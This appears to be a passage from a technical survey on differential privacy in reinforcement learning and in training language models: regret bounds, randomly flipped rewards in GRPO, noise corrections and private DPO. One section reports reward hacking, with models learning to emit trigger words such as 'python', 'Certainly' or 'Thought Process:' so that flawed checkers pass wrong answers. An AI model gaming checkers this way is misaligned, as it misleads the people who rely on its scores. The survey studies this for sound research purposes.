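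Qiao and Wang describe privacy as free in the long run, but this may take a very large number of steps. Their condition is that ε exceeds S^1.5 × A^0.5 × H²/√T, where S is the number of states, A the number of actions, H the number of steps per episode and T the total number of steps. With 6 states, 2 actions, 20 steps per episode and ε = 1, the condition requires more than about 69 million steps, or 3.5 million episodes, before counting constants and logarithms.

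### When the learner never sees the true data

Under local privacy, users can't send their state to the agent and wait for advice, because the state itself is private. *Local Differential Privacy for Regret Minimization in Reinforcement Learning* (Garcelon, Pike-Burke and colleagues, 2020) describes a protocol in which the agent instead sends each user its complete policy. The user follows the policy on their own device, so their actions can depend fully on the true state and the impossibility result doesn't apply. The user then returns a summary made of noisy counts, because adding noise to each state and reward separately would produce a sequence of events that makes no sense.

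Richard (2026), in *Improved regret bounds in tabular RL under local differential privacy*, determines the cost almost exactly for episodes of one step, which are contextual bandits with S contexts. The algorithm, Exp3-OUE, repeats these steps for each user:

1. The agent keeps a weight for every action in every context, and all weights start at 1. Actions with higher weights are more likely, but every action keeps a small minimum probability. The agent draws one action for each context and sends the user the full list.
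2. The user takes the action listed for their context and receives a reward between 0 and 1. They reduce it to one bit by random rounding.
3. The user writes a list of S zeros, one for each context. If the bit is 1, they change the entry for their own context to 1.
4. The user randomizes every entry. A 1 stays 1 with a probability of 50%, and a 0 becomes 1 with probability 1/(e^ε + 1). They send the result to the agent.
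5. For each context, the agent credits the reported entry to the action it had listed there. It divides the entry by the probability of having drawn that action, and raises the action's weight accordingly.

The division in the last step corrects for some actions being tried more often than others. If an action had only a 10% chance of being on the list, a report of 1 counts as 10. The agent doesn't correct for the false 1s that the noise creates. On average, they add the same amount to every action in a context, so they don't favour any action, and Richard notes that subtracting them would increase the regret.

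With 100 contexts and ε = 0.5, each 0 has a 38% chance of becoming a 1, so a typical message contains about 37 false 1s. The entry for the user's actual context is 1 half the time if the reward bit was 1, and 38% of the time if it was 0. The agent has to learn from that difference without knowing which entry is for the user's actual context.

Richard proves that, for ε up to 1, the regret is of the order of S√(AK)/ε, apart from a factor of at most √log A, and that no other locally private algorithm can do substantially better in the worst case. Without privacy, the regret is of the order of √(SAK), so privacy multiplies it by √S/ε, which is 20 with 100 contexts and ε = 0.5. The average loss per episode is inversely proportional to the square root of the number of episodes, so reaching the same average loss takes about 400 times as many episodes. If an agent needed 400,000 episodes without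 privacy, it would need about 160 million with it, up to constants.

### Comparing the bounds

The table gives regret after K episodes, omitting constants and logarithmic factors. "Varying" means the environment's rules may differ between the steps of an episode, which makes the problem harder. Richard's results are for ε up to 1.

| Algorithm from | Rules | Best possible without privacy | Joint privacy | Local privacy |
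|---|---|---|---|---|
| Vietri and colleagues (corrected) | Varying | H√(HSAK) | H²S√(AK) + S²AH³/ε | – |
| Chowdhury and Zhou | Varying | H√(HSAK) | H²√(SAK) + S²AH³/ε | H²√(SAK) + S²AH³√K/ε |
| Qiao and Wang | Varying | H√(HSAK) | H√(HSAK) + S²AH³/ε | H√(HSAK) + S²AH³√K/ε |
| Garcelon and colleagues | Fixed | H√(SAK) | – | HS√(HAK) + S²AH³√K/ε |
| Richard | Fixed | H√(SAK) | – | H²S²√(AK)/ε |
| Richard, one-step episodes | Fixed | √(SAK) | – | S√(AK)/ε |

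Under joint privacy, the term containing ε doesn't grow with K, so its share of the regret shrinks towards zero as K increases. Under local privacy, it grows with √K, like the main term, so more data never makes it negligible. The difference arises because each running total in the counters contains at most a few dozen noisy numbers under joint privacy, whereas every user adds separate noise under local privacy, and the combined error grows in proportion to √K.

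With 6 states, 2 actions, 20 steps and ε = 1, the extra term under joint privacy is 576,000. The worst possible regret is 20 per episode, so this term alone makes the bound uninformative for the first 29,000 episodes. The bound of Garcelon and colleagues is uninformative for the first 830 million episodes, and Richard's for the first million. These figures ignore constants, and an algorithm may do better than its guarantee. Richard also proves a lower bound of HS√(AK)/ε for longer episodes, which is a factor of HS below the best known algorithm at small ε.

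The additive cost of joint privacy is a result about small problems, where the agent can keep a counter for every state. Real services have too many states for that and describe them by d features instead. According to *Beyond Covariance Matrix* (2025), Shariff and Sheffet's algorithm for this case has a regret of

$$d\sqrt{T} + \frac{d^{3/4}\sqrt{T}}{\sqrt{\varepsilon}}$$

Here privacy multiplies the main term, even though the agent sees the true data. But the privacy part is larger than the non-private part only if ε is below 1/√d, which is 0.1 for 100 features. *Beyond Covariance Matrix* also presents methods it describes as near-optimal, so some of the extra regret may come from the older algorithm. *Differentially Private Reinforcement Learning with Linear Function Approximation* (Zhou, 2022) extends the approach to longer episodes. The regret doesn't depend on the number of states,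 and the extra regret from privacy again grows with 1/√ε.

Some services could use an arrangement between joint and local privacy, in which users add a little noise themselves and a trusted intermediary shuffles their reports so that the agent can't link them to individuals. *Privacy Amplification via Shuffling for Linear Contextual Bandits* (2021) studies this option because local privacy raises regret much more than joint privacy does. For contextual problems under shuffling, *Differentially Private Stochastic Linear Bandits* lists a best regret that grows as T^(3/5), somewhat faster than √T.

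### Hiding the reward but not the state

All of these guarantees protect a user's whole trajectory, both the states they passed through and their rewards. If only the rewards need to be secret, privacy should hinder learning much less.

Richard compares a contextual bandit problem with S contexts and A actions to an ordinary bandit problem with S × A options. Both require learning the same number of averages, but under local privacy the ordinary problem's regret is √(SAK)/ε, which is lower by a factor of √S. The contextual problem is harder because the agent doesn't know which context a noisy reward came from.

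If the context were public, the agent could run a separate private bandit algorithm for each context, and the total regret would be at most about √(SAK)/ε. This bound is an inference from the known bandit result, and Richard doesn't state it as a theorem. In the example with 100 contexts and ε = 0.5, the factor would drop from 20 to 2, and the data needed from 400 times as much to 4 times. Richard's full formula, without the simplification for small ε, gives factors of about 25 and 4, or 630 and 17 times the data. The 17 is 1/J², the same as for randomly flipped labels.

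PUCB's bonus suggests a similar saving for longer episodes under joint privacy. In the factor 1 + SH, the 1 comes from noise in the rewards and SH from noise in the next-state counts. With 6 states and 20 steps the factor is 121, so nearly all of the privacy bonus comes from hiding where users went. Without noise in the visit and next-state counts, the privacy bonus should be more than a hundred times smaller, but confirming the effect on total regret would require redoing the regret proof.

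A few algorithms protect only the rewards, including a version of Q-learning that adds noise to its value estimates. They suit tasks in which the states are harmless or already public, as prompts often are in chatbot training. In medicine, the states can be more sensitive than the rewards. *Differentially Private Policy Gradient* (2025) gives an example in which a trajectory is a day of a patient's measurements and the state includes blood glucose and insulin levels.

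Public states can also reveal the rewards. Zhou describes a phone keyboard that suggests the next word. The state is the text typed so far, and the reward depends on whether the user accepts the suggestion. Anyone who sees the next state can see which word the user chose, so adding noise to the reward would not hide whether the user accepted the suggestion.

### Experiments

Chowdhury and Zhou tested their algorithms on RiverSwim, a standard problem with six states in a row. Moving left always works and leads to a small reward. Moving right often fails but leads to a larger one, so an agent that explores too little settles for the small reward. Over 20,000 episodes of 20 steps, the extra regret under joint privacy levelled off, while under local privacy it stayed high. Qiao and Wang found the same pattern over 50,000 episodes. In both experiments, a smaller ε led to more regret, and the results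 match the theory.

Chowdhury and Zhou also tuned the size of the confidence bonuses in these tests, with good reason. At ε = 1, with natural logarithms and a 5% chance of failure, their formula allows for an error of about 24,000 in each visit count under joint privacy. No count can exceed 20,000 in an experiment of that length, so an agent using the unchanged formula would have treated every action as almost unexplored until the end.

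Larger problems need neural networks, and private training adds noise to their updates rather than to counters. *Differentially Private Policy Gradient* applies this to PPO, a widely used training method, and tests it on standard control tasks, averaging each result over at least ten runs. The private version kept most of ordinary PPO's performance, especially on HalfCheetah, in which a simulated two-legged animal learns to run.

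*On the Sample Complexity of Differentially Private Policy Optimization* (2025) reports scores for CartPole, where an agent balances a pole on a moving cart for up to 500 points. The experiments used small networks, 1,000 training episodes and δ = 10⁻⁵. A private version of natural policy gradient, a method that accounts for how much each update changes the agent's behavior, scored about 500 at ε = 5 and lower at ε = 3. Plain policy gradient scored only about 334 without privacy, so the training method affected scores more than the noise did in this test.

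These budgets are looser than those in the theoretical work, which mostly focuses on ε up to 1. At ε = 5, an observer who starts with even odds on a hidden yes-or-no fact can become 99% certain of it. At ε = 3, which the CartPole study calls a strong guarantee, the observer can still become 95% certain.

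## Training language models on randomly wrong rewards

Automatic checkers make mistakes. One that compares text may reject "0.5" because the answer key has "1/2", and unit tests may pass a program that fails on an untested input. To measure how much such mistakes matter, researchers have trained language models on verdicts they flipped at random, at rates they chose. They weren't studying privacy, but a random flip affects training in the same way whatever its purpose, so their results also show how much randomized response would impair RLVR.

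### Why learning speed depends on J

Rad, Filom and colleagues (2026), in *Rate or Fate?*, derive what random flips do to GRPO, the method that compares each answer's reward with the average for its group. Consider one prompt, which the model answers wrongly with probability p. The checker passes right answers at its true-positive rate (TPR) and wrong ones at its false-positive rate (FPR). Youden's index J is the first rate minus the second, or 1 − 2f if flips with probability f are the only errors. The average reward is then

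$$q = (1-p)\,\mathrm{TPR} + p\,\mathrm{FPR} = \mathrm{TPR} - Jp$$

GRPO subtracts the group's average from each reward and divides by the group's standard deviation. The result, called the advantage, determines how strongly the update raises or lowers the probability of that answer. In a large group, the average is q and the standard deviation is σ = √(q(1−q)). A right answer therefore has an average advantage of (TPR − q)/σ and a wrong one (FPR − q)/σ. The difference between them is

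$$\frac{\mathrm{TPR}-\mathrm{FPR}}{\sigma} = \frac{J}{\sigma}$$

The probability of a wrong answer changes in proportion to this difference. It also changes more slowly near 0 and 1, partly because the model then rarely produces both kinds of answer for comparison. With a learning rate of η, Rad and colleagues get

$$\frac{dp}{dt} = -\eta\,\frac{J}{\sigma}\,p^2(1-p)^2$$

J is the only factor that can be zero or negative while the model still gives both right and wrong answers. If J is positive, wrong answers become rarer. If J is zero, their share drifts in no consistent direction, and if J is negative, they come to dominate.

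Rad and colleagues conclude that noise changes the speed of learning but not the final result, as long as J is positive. With 40% flips, J is 0.2, so a model that gets half its answers right learns at a fifth of the normal speed. On a prompt it gets right only 5% of the time, it learns about 11 times more slowly than normal. The slowdown is greater there because rewards on such a prompt normally have a small σ, and dividing by it magnifies the rare successes. Flips remove this magnification by keeping σ near 0.5.

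The last errors take even longer to remove. According to the formulas for the late stage of training, reducing wrong answers to 1% takes about 12 times as many steps when 40% of rewards are flipped as when none are, and reducing them to 0.1% takes about 39 times as many.

These formulas describe average movement and leave out the random scatter in the updates. At an unchanged learning rate, the number of steps grows roughly as 1/J, but the scatter accumulates over the extra steps. Keeping the scatter at its original level requires reducing the learning rate by the factor J. The number of steps then grows as 1/J², the same scaling as for estimating a preference from flipped labels.

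The conclusion about the final result also assumes that nothing pulls the model back towards its starting point. Trainers often add a penalty, with a strength β, for moving away from the original model. El Mansouri, Izzati and colleagues (2025), in *Noise-corrected GRPO*, prove that noise then lowers the accuracy at which training settles. Their result amounts to

$$\log\frac{a}{1-a} = \log\frac{a_0}{1-a_0} + \frac{J}{\beta\sigma}$$

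where a₀ is the starting accuracy and a the final one. For a prompt with a starting accuracy of 20% and β = 0.1, training settles at almost 100% without noise and at 94% with 40% flips. At β = 1, the figures are 68% and 27%. More training would not close either gap, although a weaker penalty would.

### A test on Python problems

Rad and colleagues tested the prediction by training Qwen2.5-3B, a small language model, on 10,239 Python problems. They used groups of eight answers, did not penalize the model for moving away from its original version, and ran each setting five times for 1,410 steps. The table shows the share of 594 other problems that the model solved on its first attempt, which was 12.8% before training. The ε column gives the privacy budget that the same flips would provide for a single verdict.

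| J | Wrong answers passed | Right answers failed | ε | Solved after training |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0% | 0% | unlimited | 20.8% |
| 0.7 | 20% | 10% | 2.1 | 18.6% |
| 0.3 | 0% | 70% | unlimited | 16.0% |
| 0.3 | 70% | 0% | unlimited | 14.6% |
| 0 | 50% | 50% | 0 | 13.4% |
| −0.1 | 60% | 50% | 0.22 | 0.16% |

The results change direction at J = 0, as predicted. The runs ended while the scores from noisy and clean training were still far apart, so the results don't show that noisy training eventually catches up.

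If the model solves 12.8% of problems, the checker with J = 0.3 that errs only by rejecting right answers has a σ of 0.19, and the one that errs only by accepting wrong answers has a σ of 0.44. The model should therefore learn faster early on with the first checker, although in groups of eight this advantage shrinks because most groups contain no passes. Neither checker would protect privacy. With the first, for example, a single pass proves that the answer was right.

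The collapse at J = −0.1 has the clearest implication for privacy. Each verdict carried less than a hundredth of a bit of information, and an observer who started with even odds could become at most 56% sure of the true verdict. Yet over about 160,000 verdicts, the model learned the reversed preference so well that it almost stopped producing correct programs. Rad and colleagues caution that a deteriorating model may write longer answers, and the software gives zero reward to any over the length limit. This rejects more correct answers and may have pushed J below −0.1.

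### How much noise models tolerate

*Checking the Checkers* (Gupta and Joshi, 2026) reviews 58 studies of faulty checkers, some of which seem to contradict each other. In one of the most encouraging experiments, Lv and colleagues trained Qwen2.5-7B with the rewards flipped on 40% of questions. Its score on MATH-500, a standard set of mathematics problems, rose from 4.8% to 72.0%, compared with 75.9% when trained without flips. With half the questions flipped, the model learned nothing, as the theory predicts when J = 0. But Llama-3.1-8B collapsed at 30% flips, where J is 0.4 and the theory predicts only slower learning.

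Plesner, Guzmán and Athalye (2026), in *An Imperfect Verifier is Good Enough*, also found high tolerance when each flip applied to every answer in a group. They trained Qwen3 8B on 374 short Python problems and tested it on 90 others, using the share of unit tests passed as the reward. At flip rates up to 20%, the average score late in training stayed within 1 percentage point of the score without noise, and at 30% it was 2 points lower. These estimates are rough, and the 95% interval for the difference at 20% runs from a loss of 2.9 points to a gain of 1.8. Performance dropped substantially at flip rates of 40% and above.

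They also compared four ways of distributing flips at a rate of 10%. The table shows the best test score for two models. Most of the noisy settings had only one or two runs.

| What each flip reverses | Qwen3 8B | GLM4 9B |
|---|---|---|
| No flips | 0.900 | 0.905 |
| All tests on all answers in the group | 0.891 | 0.900 |
| One test on all answers in the group | 0.893 | 0.891 |
| All tests on one answer | 0.864 | 0.866 |
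| One test on one answer | 0.854 | 0.875 |

Flipping a whole group changes the sign of every advantage in it but not the size. If this happens with probability f, the average update is 1 − 2f times the clean one. Flipping single answers can also create differences between rewards that should be equal. If all eight answers are right, a clean checker gives them equal rewards and the model learns nothing from the group. With 10% independent flips, there is a 57% chance that at least one is marked wrong. If exactly one is, normalization gives it an advantage of −2.65 and each of the others +0.38, so the update strongly discourages a right answer. These mistakes cancel on average, but they make training more erratic.

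El Mansouri and colleagues flipped the reward for each answer independently and found losses between 0.2 and 30.7 percentage points. When 30% of wrong answers passed and 40% of right ones failed, Llama-3.2-3B lost 0.2 points on a mathematics benchmark, while Qwen3-4B lost 27.4. Llama-3.2-1B had the largest loss, on easier problems with error rates of 40% and 50%.

Gupta and Joshi attribute part of the disagreement to the training set-up. El Mansouri and colleagues used a fixed number of passes through the data and a penalty for moving away from the original model. Either can cause a model that learns more slowly to finish with lower accuracy. They also omitted GRPO's usual limit on how far one update can change the probability of a word. In a short test, restoring this limit raised the score after training with noise by about 6 points.

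The difference between whole-group and single-answer flips explains some of the rest, but the differences between models remain puzzling. Llama did worse than Qwen in Lv and colleagues' experiment, while Llama-3.2-3B did much better than Qwen3-4B in El Mansouri and colleagues' experiment, so model family alone can't be the reason. Llama-3.2-3B may have lost little because it had little to gain from training. Evidence on models other than Qwen is also thin, since 44 of the 46 training studies that Gupta and Joshi reviewed used a Qwen model.

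### Forty percent flips as a privacy budget

If each verdict is flipped independently with 40% probability, its privacy budget is ln(0.6/0.4), or about 0.41. This low budget covers only one verdict, and RLVR collects many on the same question. Suppose the secret is a company's yes-or-no judgement of whether a contract clause is acceptable. The model answers "yes" or "no", and the checker compares the answer with that judgement. Eight answers with fresh flips have a combined budget of 3.2, and ten passes through the data produce 80 verdicts with a combined budget of 32. Someone who infers the judgement from each verdict and takes the majority will be right about 97% of the time.

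If the checker instead decides once per question whether to flip the reward, and keeps that decision for all answers and all passes, the budget stays at 0.41, and an observer who starts with even odds can never be more than 60% sure. Lv and colleagues' noise has this form if the same questions stay flipped throughout training. Plesner and colleagues made a new random decision each time a question came up, and applied it to the whole group of answers, so ten passes would give a budget of 4.1.

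Flipping all the verdicts on a question together protects the judgement only if the question has two possible answers. Suppose the model answers a mathematics problem with 12, 12, 12, 15, 9, 12, 30 and 7, and the right answer is 12. If the verdicts are flipped, the four 12s fail and the other four answers pass. But 15, 9, 30 and 7 can't all be right, so anyone who sees the verdicts can tell that they were flipped and that the answer is 12. The 40% flips on mathematics questions therefore show how much noise training can tolerate, but they would not hide an answer key.

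To protect the key, its owner could replace some of the answers with random ones before training and have the checker use the altered key. Any number of later verdicts would then stay within the original budget. The share of true answers that can be kept at a given ε depends on the number of possible answers. In the American AIME competition, answers are whole numbers from 0 to 999, so keeping the true answer 60% of the time corresponds to ε = 7.3. At ε = 0.41, the true answer would be kept for only about one question in 670.

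The closest experiment in Gupta and Joshi's review is by Zhu and colleagues, who replaced correct answer keys with wrong answers the model itself had given. Accuracy across five mathematics benchmarks fell by 1.5 points when 10% of the keys were wrong and by 9.8 points when all were wrong. Using random numbers as keys would probably mislead a model less, because it would seldom produce them. Every answer in the group would then be marked wrong, so the model would learn nothing from that question.

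### When random rewards raise scores

The loss was only 9.8 points with every key wrong, so it is unclear how much a model's improvement depends on the rewards. Gupta and Joshi report that Shao and colleagues raised Qwen2.5-Math-7B's accuracy on MATH-500 by 21.4 points with completely random rewards, compared with 29.1 points with correct rewards. Llama and OLMo2 models improved little or got worse, and the gains largely disappeared on AIME 2025, a newer set of problems.

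Chen, Li and colleagues (2025) define a random reward in *Exploration vs Exploitation* as a coin toss that is independent of both the question and the answer. It has J = 0 and ε = 0, so it carries no information about which answers are correct. Any improvement has to come from the model's existing abilities, the training method or the way the test measures success.

Shao and colleagues attribute the gains to the limit on each update. If an update can raise a word's probability by at most 20%, a word at 50% can gain 10 percentage points, while one at 1% can gain only 0.2. This could strengthen the model's existing tendencies, such as Qwen2.5-Math's frequent use of code to reason through problems. Chen and colleagues calculate that the resulting bias is too small to act as a useful learning signal. They find that the limit makes the model more certain of its answers, but that this alone doesn't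 guarantee better performance.

Another explanation is that the model had already seen the test problems. Gupta and Joshi cite a study in which Qwen2.5-Math-7B, shown the first 60% of each MATH-500 problem, could reproduce the rest for 54.6% of them. Llama-3.1-8B did so for 3.8%. On an uncontaminated benchmark, only correct rewards gave stable gains. This is strong evidence that memorized problems inflated the scores, but memorization may not explain all of the gains, since Chen and colleagues report that random rewards also improved Llama and QwQ models. They also cite experiments by Oertell and colleagues in which random rewards gave no consistent improvement and sometimes did harm.

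A high score after training on noisy rewards is therefore weak evidence that the model learned from the information in them. Testing this requires a comparison run with coin-toss rewards. In Rad and colleagues' experiment, such a run gained only 0.6 points, against 8.0 with a perfect checker, and Lv and colleagues' model learned nothing when 50% of the rewards were flipped. The improvement in those two experiments must have depended mostly on the information in the rewards. For Qwen2.5-Math on MATH-500, however, random rewards produced about three quarters of the gain without revealing anything about the right answers, so the score is a poor measure of how much the model learned from its reward source.

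### Errors a model can learn to trigger

Random flips are equally likely for every answer with the same true verdict, so a model can't raise its reward by finding answers that are more likely to be flipped. A systematic error depends on some feature of the answer, such as a keyword or its format. If that feature makes the checker pass wrong answers, the model can learn to produce it.

Gupta and Joshi describe controlled tests by Egashira and colleagues on arithmetic tasks. When the checker passed any answer containing the word "python", true accuracy ended at 0.6%, compared with 85.6% with a clean checker. When it passed answers that opened with "Certainly", accuracy levelled off at 64.3%. The harm depended on how much the trigger raised the reward and how often the model initially used it. The model did not adopt a trigger that worked only half the time.

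Language models used as checkers can have similar flaws. In a case from the same review, 94% of a model's outputs became the phrase "Thought Process:" because the judge accepted it. *Reinforcement Learning with Verifiable yet Noisy Rewards under Imperfect Verifiers* (Cai, Wang and colleagues, 2025) compared a small language-model judge with a fixed set of rules for checking mathematics. Across six benchmarks, Llama-3.2-3B averaged 12.6% before training, 15.9% after training with the rules and 8.7% after training with the judge.

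Deliberate flips would not prevent this kind of exploitation. They shrink the average reward difference for a trigger and the difference between right and wrong answers by the same factor J, so the model would find the trigger and learn the task more slowly. Noise makes a trigger less attractive only if it weakens the trigger's reward but not the reward for right answers, as in the test where the trigger worked half the time.

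Keeping flips fixed also loses some of the safety of random noise, because a wrong answer that passes due to a stored flip will pass on every attempt, and the model can learn to repeat it. The damage should stay limited, because the same answer to another question gets a separate flip, and the flipped questions share no pattern the model could recognise. A fixed flip is thus much less dangerous than a keyword that makes any answer pass, but it may still be worse for training than fresh flips, which average out on each question.

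### Correcting for known flips

The standard correction for known error rates subtracts the false-positive rate from each reward and divides by J, as for flipped comparisons. It has no effect in ordinary GRPO, because subtracting the group's average and dividing by its standard deviation cancels the shift and rescaling.

El Mansouri and colleagues get around this in two ways. In GRPO, they divide by an estimate of the noise-free standard deviation. They also use Dr. GRPO, a variant that subtracts the average but doesn't divide by the standard deviation. If the whole dataset shares one pair of error rates, the correction in Dr. GRPO just multiplies every reward update by 1/J. This doesn't show which verdicts were wrong, but it restores the strength of the reward relative to the penalty for leaving the original model. It also magnifies the scatter.

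The table shows their Dr. GRPO results on GSM8K, a set of school mathematics problems. The error rates are the share of wrong answers marked right and the share of right answers marked wrong. As before, ε applies to a single verdict.

| Error rates | ε | Qwen3-0.6B | Corrected | Llama-3.2-1B | Corrected |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | unlimited | 74.3% | – | 65.7% | – |
| 5% and 15% | 2.8 | 71.1% | 71.8% | 60.1% | 70.6% |
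| 10% and 20% | 2.1 | 69.4% | 71.2% | 59.8% | 71.0% |
| 20% and 30% | 1.3 | 65.9% | 70.6% | 53.0% | 68.5% |
| 30% and 40% | 0.69 | 62.2% | 68.3% | 50.2% | 54.7% |
| 40% and 50% | 0.22 | 48.4% | 56.3% | 35.0% | 38.5% |

The correction helped in every case, but at the two smallest budgets it recovered about half or less of the score Qwen had lost to noise. Llama scored higher with mild noise and correction than without noise. El Mansouri and colleagues suggest that the correction also acts as regularization, which discourages a model from fitting its training data too closely. But the corrected update is on average the same as the update without noise, so the improvement would have to come from the added randomness or from variation between runs.

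That variation may be large. In a separate test with GRPO and a real reward model, correcting only the rewards lowered the score from 76.5% to 72.8%, even though normalization should have cancelled the correction completely. Gains of two or three points in these experiments are therefore weak evidence.

Cai and colleagues propose an alternative that needs only the false-negative rate, ρ. A pass gets a weight of ρ and a fail gets −(1 − ρ). If ρ is 20%, the weights are 0.2 and −0.8. A right answer then passes 80% of the time, so its average weight is 0.8 × 0.2 − 0.2 × 0.8 = 0. A wrong answer has an average weight of −J. The method therefore works by discouraging wrong answers. It also avoids dividing by J, which makes training erratic when J is small.

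They tested both corrections on noise that depended on the answer's format. The checker passed 20% of wrong answers. It failed 5% of right answers in some formats and 45% in others. Qwen2.5-Math-1.5B averaged 20.3% before training and fell to 17.6% after training on the noisy rewards, although J was positive for every format. It reached 31.2% with the standard correction and 31.9% with the alternative. The corrected runs also skipped GRPO's usual rescaling, so the corrections may not account for all of the improvement.

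The trainer has to estimate a naturally faulty checker's error rates before correcting for them. Cai and colleagues sent a sample of rejected answers to a second checker, and their corrections raised accuracy by between 1.4 and 2.4 points over the rules alone. El Mansouri and colleagues set aside a fifth of the data for the estimate, and their corrections raised accuracy by up to 6.7 points. Deliberate noise is easier to correct because its designer knows the flip rate exactly. Publishing the rate doesn't weaken the privacy guarantee, which already assumes that observers know it.

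Correction uses only the noisy verdicts, so it doesn't change the privacy budget for each verdict. A rater or the owner of an answer key therefore benefits from the better performance without losing more privacy. But correction also makes flipping rewards less effective at keeping a system from learning the objective, because the trainer can make up for much of the slowdown.

Both corrections assume that all right answers are equally likely to be marked wrong, and that all wrong answers are equally likely to be marked right. An altered answer key breaks this assumption because the errors then depend on the question and on which answer replaced the true one. Gupta and Joshi report that when Zhu and colleagues used the model's own mistakes as keys, the correction based on the false-negative rate failed even when given the true error rates.

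## Aligning language models under differential privacy

Developers can apply differential privacy at any step of training a chatbot on people's comparisons. Raters or data collectors can randomize the labels. The trainer can add noise while fitting the reward model or while adjusting the language model itself. A service can also add noise later, when it picks an answer to show a user. Noise at one step protects everything computed from that step's output, so one noisy step is enough if the comparisons reach the model only through that step.

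Preference labels can also leak through the supervised fine-tuning that trainers usually run before DPO. In this round, the model learns to imitate example answers, normally the ones raters preferred, so the labels affect training without any added noise. Jiang, Xiao and colleagues (2026), in *Private Direct Preference Optimization for LLM Alignment*, prevent this by having the model imitate both answers to each prompt equally. The model still learns the dataset's format and style, but this round no longer depends on which answer the rater chose.

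### Noise in the gradients

Language models learn in small updates. For each example, the training software computes a gradient, a list with one number per parameter that shows how to change the model to do better on that example. The standard private method is DP-SGD (differentially private stochastic gradient descent), which computes each update as follows:

1. It computes a separate gradient g for each of the m examples in a batch.
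2. If a gradient is longer than a fixed length C, it shrinks the gradient to that length.
3. It adds up the shortened gradients and adds independent Gaussian noise to every entry of the sum.
4. It divides the result by m and updates the model.

$$\tilde g = \frac{1}{m}\left(\sum_{i=1}^{m} g_i \min\left(1, \frac{C}{\lVert g_i \rVert}\right) + \mathcal{N}(0, \sigma^2 C^2 I)\right)$$

The clipping in step 2 limits how much one example can change the sum, and σ sets the noise relative to that limit. Accounting software calculates the σ that fits the privacy budget and the planned number of updates, so the quoted ε covers all passes over the data.

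DP-SGD protects the whole record, meaning the prompt, both answers and the label. This matters when the prompts come from users. *Privacy-Preserving Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback via Decoupled Reward Modeling* (Cho and Sun, 2026) gives the example of a 35-year-old software engineer in the Bay Area who asks about drugs for early-onset Parkinson's disease. Hiding only which answer this person preferred would leave the prompt exposed, and the prompt contains the most sensitive information.

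When the prompts and answers are public, DP-SGD adds far more noise than is needed to protect the preference labels, because it adds noise to every parameter. Jiang and colleagues tried it on DPO with Qwen2.5-3B, which has about 3 billion parameters, using a clipping norm of C = 1 and a noise multiplier of σ = 0.37. The sum of 64 clipped gradients has a length of at most 64, while the noise has a length of about 0.37 × √(3 × 10⁹), or 20,000. The noise along any single direction is small, so a signal that many examples share can survive, but the noise also makes small random changes to billions of parameters.

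After one pass at ε = 16, the model ranked 55% of test pairs correctly, compared with 64% after ordinary DPO. Varying the clipping length from 0.1 to 100 made no clear difference. A privacy budget of 16 is so loose that an observer could go from even odds about a record to near certainty. Training took six times as long as usual. Each processor also had to hold the whole model, because common methods of splitting a model across processors don't provide separate gradients for each example.

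Clipping also introduces a bias. As Cho and Sun explain, the gradient for a language model depends on the logarithm of an answer's probability. If that probability is close to zero, a tiny change in the parameters can change the logarithm enormously, so these gradients have no maximum length. Clipping shortens only the long ones, which can change the average's direction even before noise is added. More data reduces the effect of the noise but not this bias.

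### Randomizing one number per comparison

If only the label is secret, there is much less to hide. In DPO, a comparison between answers A and B defines a direction v in parameter space along which A becomes more probable relative to B. This direction depends only on the model and the public text. Let ψ be the model's current probability that a rater chooses B. The update moves the model along v by an amount proportional to ψ if the rater chose A, and in the opposite direction by an amount proportional to 1 − ψ if the rater chose B.

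Jiang and colleagues' method, PrivDPO, therefore randomizes only the position on this line. If the rater chose A, it replaces ψ with

$$\tilde\psi = \begin{cases} \psi + \dfrac{1}{e^{\varepsilon}-1} & \text{with probability } \dfrac{e^{\varepsilon}}{e^{\varepsilon}+1} \\[2ex] \psi - 1 - \dfrac{1}{e^{\varepsilon}-1} & \text{with probability } \dfrac{1}{e^{\varepsilon}+1} \end{cases}$$

At the start of training, ψ is 0.5 for every pair. If the rater chose A and ε = 1, the replacement is 1.08 in 73% of cases and −1.08 in 27%, which averages to 0.5. If the rater chose B, the two probabilities are swapped. Someone who sees the update can tell which value came up, but either value is at most e times as likely under one choice as under the other.

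The software multiplies the loss for each comparison by ψ̃/ψ, which is 2.16 or −2.16 in this example, and trains as usual. This doesn't require separate gradients and adds negligible training time.

PrivDPO is mathematically the same as flipping the label at random and training with the corrected loss that Zhou and colleagues analyse. At ε = 1, that correction replaces the label with 1.58 or −0.58. If the model's prediction is 0.5, subtracting it gives 1.08 or −1.08. Jiang and colleagues argue that processing the flipped labels cannot simply remove their bias, but the correction needs only the flipped label and the flip rate.

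PrivDPO as published uses the true labels, but because of this equivalence, raters could randomly flip their own labels first and training would be equally accurate. PrivDPO also draws new random numbers each time it uses a comparison, so its guarantee of ε covers only one pass over the data. If the labels were flipped once and stored, the guarantee would cover any number of passes.

PrivDPO also needs as much extra data as randomized response does. At ε = 0.5, estimating a weak preference takes about 17 times as many labels as without noise. The Anthropic-HH dataset, which contains 161,000 comparisons of chatbot replies, then provides as much information as roughly 9,700 labels without flips. Large public datasets can still be useful after such a loss, but a company with a few thousand comparisons from its own experts might not have enough data.

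The table shows results on Anthropic-HH after one pass. Accuracy is the share of test pairs in which training raised the preferred answer's probability by a larger factor than the other answer's.

| Model | ε | Flipped labels, uncorrected | PrivDPO | DPO without privacy |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Pythia-2.8B | 0.5 | 54.6% | 56.9% | 62.5% |
| Pythia-2.8B | 1 | 58.8% | 59.8% | 62.5% |
| Qwen2.5-3B | 0.5 | 58.6% | 59.4% | 64.8% |
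| Qwen2.5-3B | 1 | 60.3% | 63.6% | 64.8% |
| Llama3.2-3B | 0.5 | 59.0% | 61.1% | 66.2% |
| Llama3.2-3B | 1 | 62.7% | 64.9% | 66.2% |

The randomized-response baseline is plain DPO on flipped labels, so the comparison measures the value of the correction. PrivDPO did better in every row. However, most results come from a single run, and the variation between runs was around 1 percentage point, as large as the smallest differences. At ε = 1, PrivDPO came within 3 points of DPO without privacy.

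Jiang and colleagues place more emphasis on the reward margin, the average gap between the model's implied rewards for the preferred and the other answer. At ε = 0.5, PrivDPO's margin was about four times that of the uncorrected baseline. The baseline ignores the flips, which multiplies small gaps by J, or 0.24 at this budget, so one would expect a fourfold difference from the scale alone. The larger margin therefore doesn't show that the model ranks answers better.

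The correction seems to help larger models more. At ε = 0.5, PrivDPO was more accurate than the uncorrected baseline by 4.3 percentage points with the 7-billion-parameter Qwen2.5 model (63.2% vs. 58.9%), 6.5 points with the 14-billion one (65.6% vs. 59.1%) and 9.7 points with the 32-billion one (65.2% vs. 55.5%).

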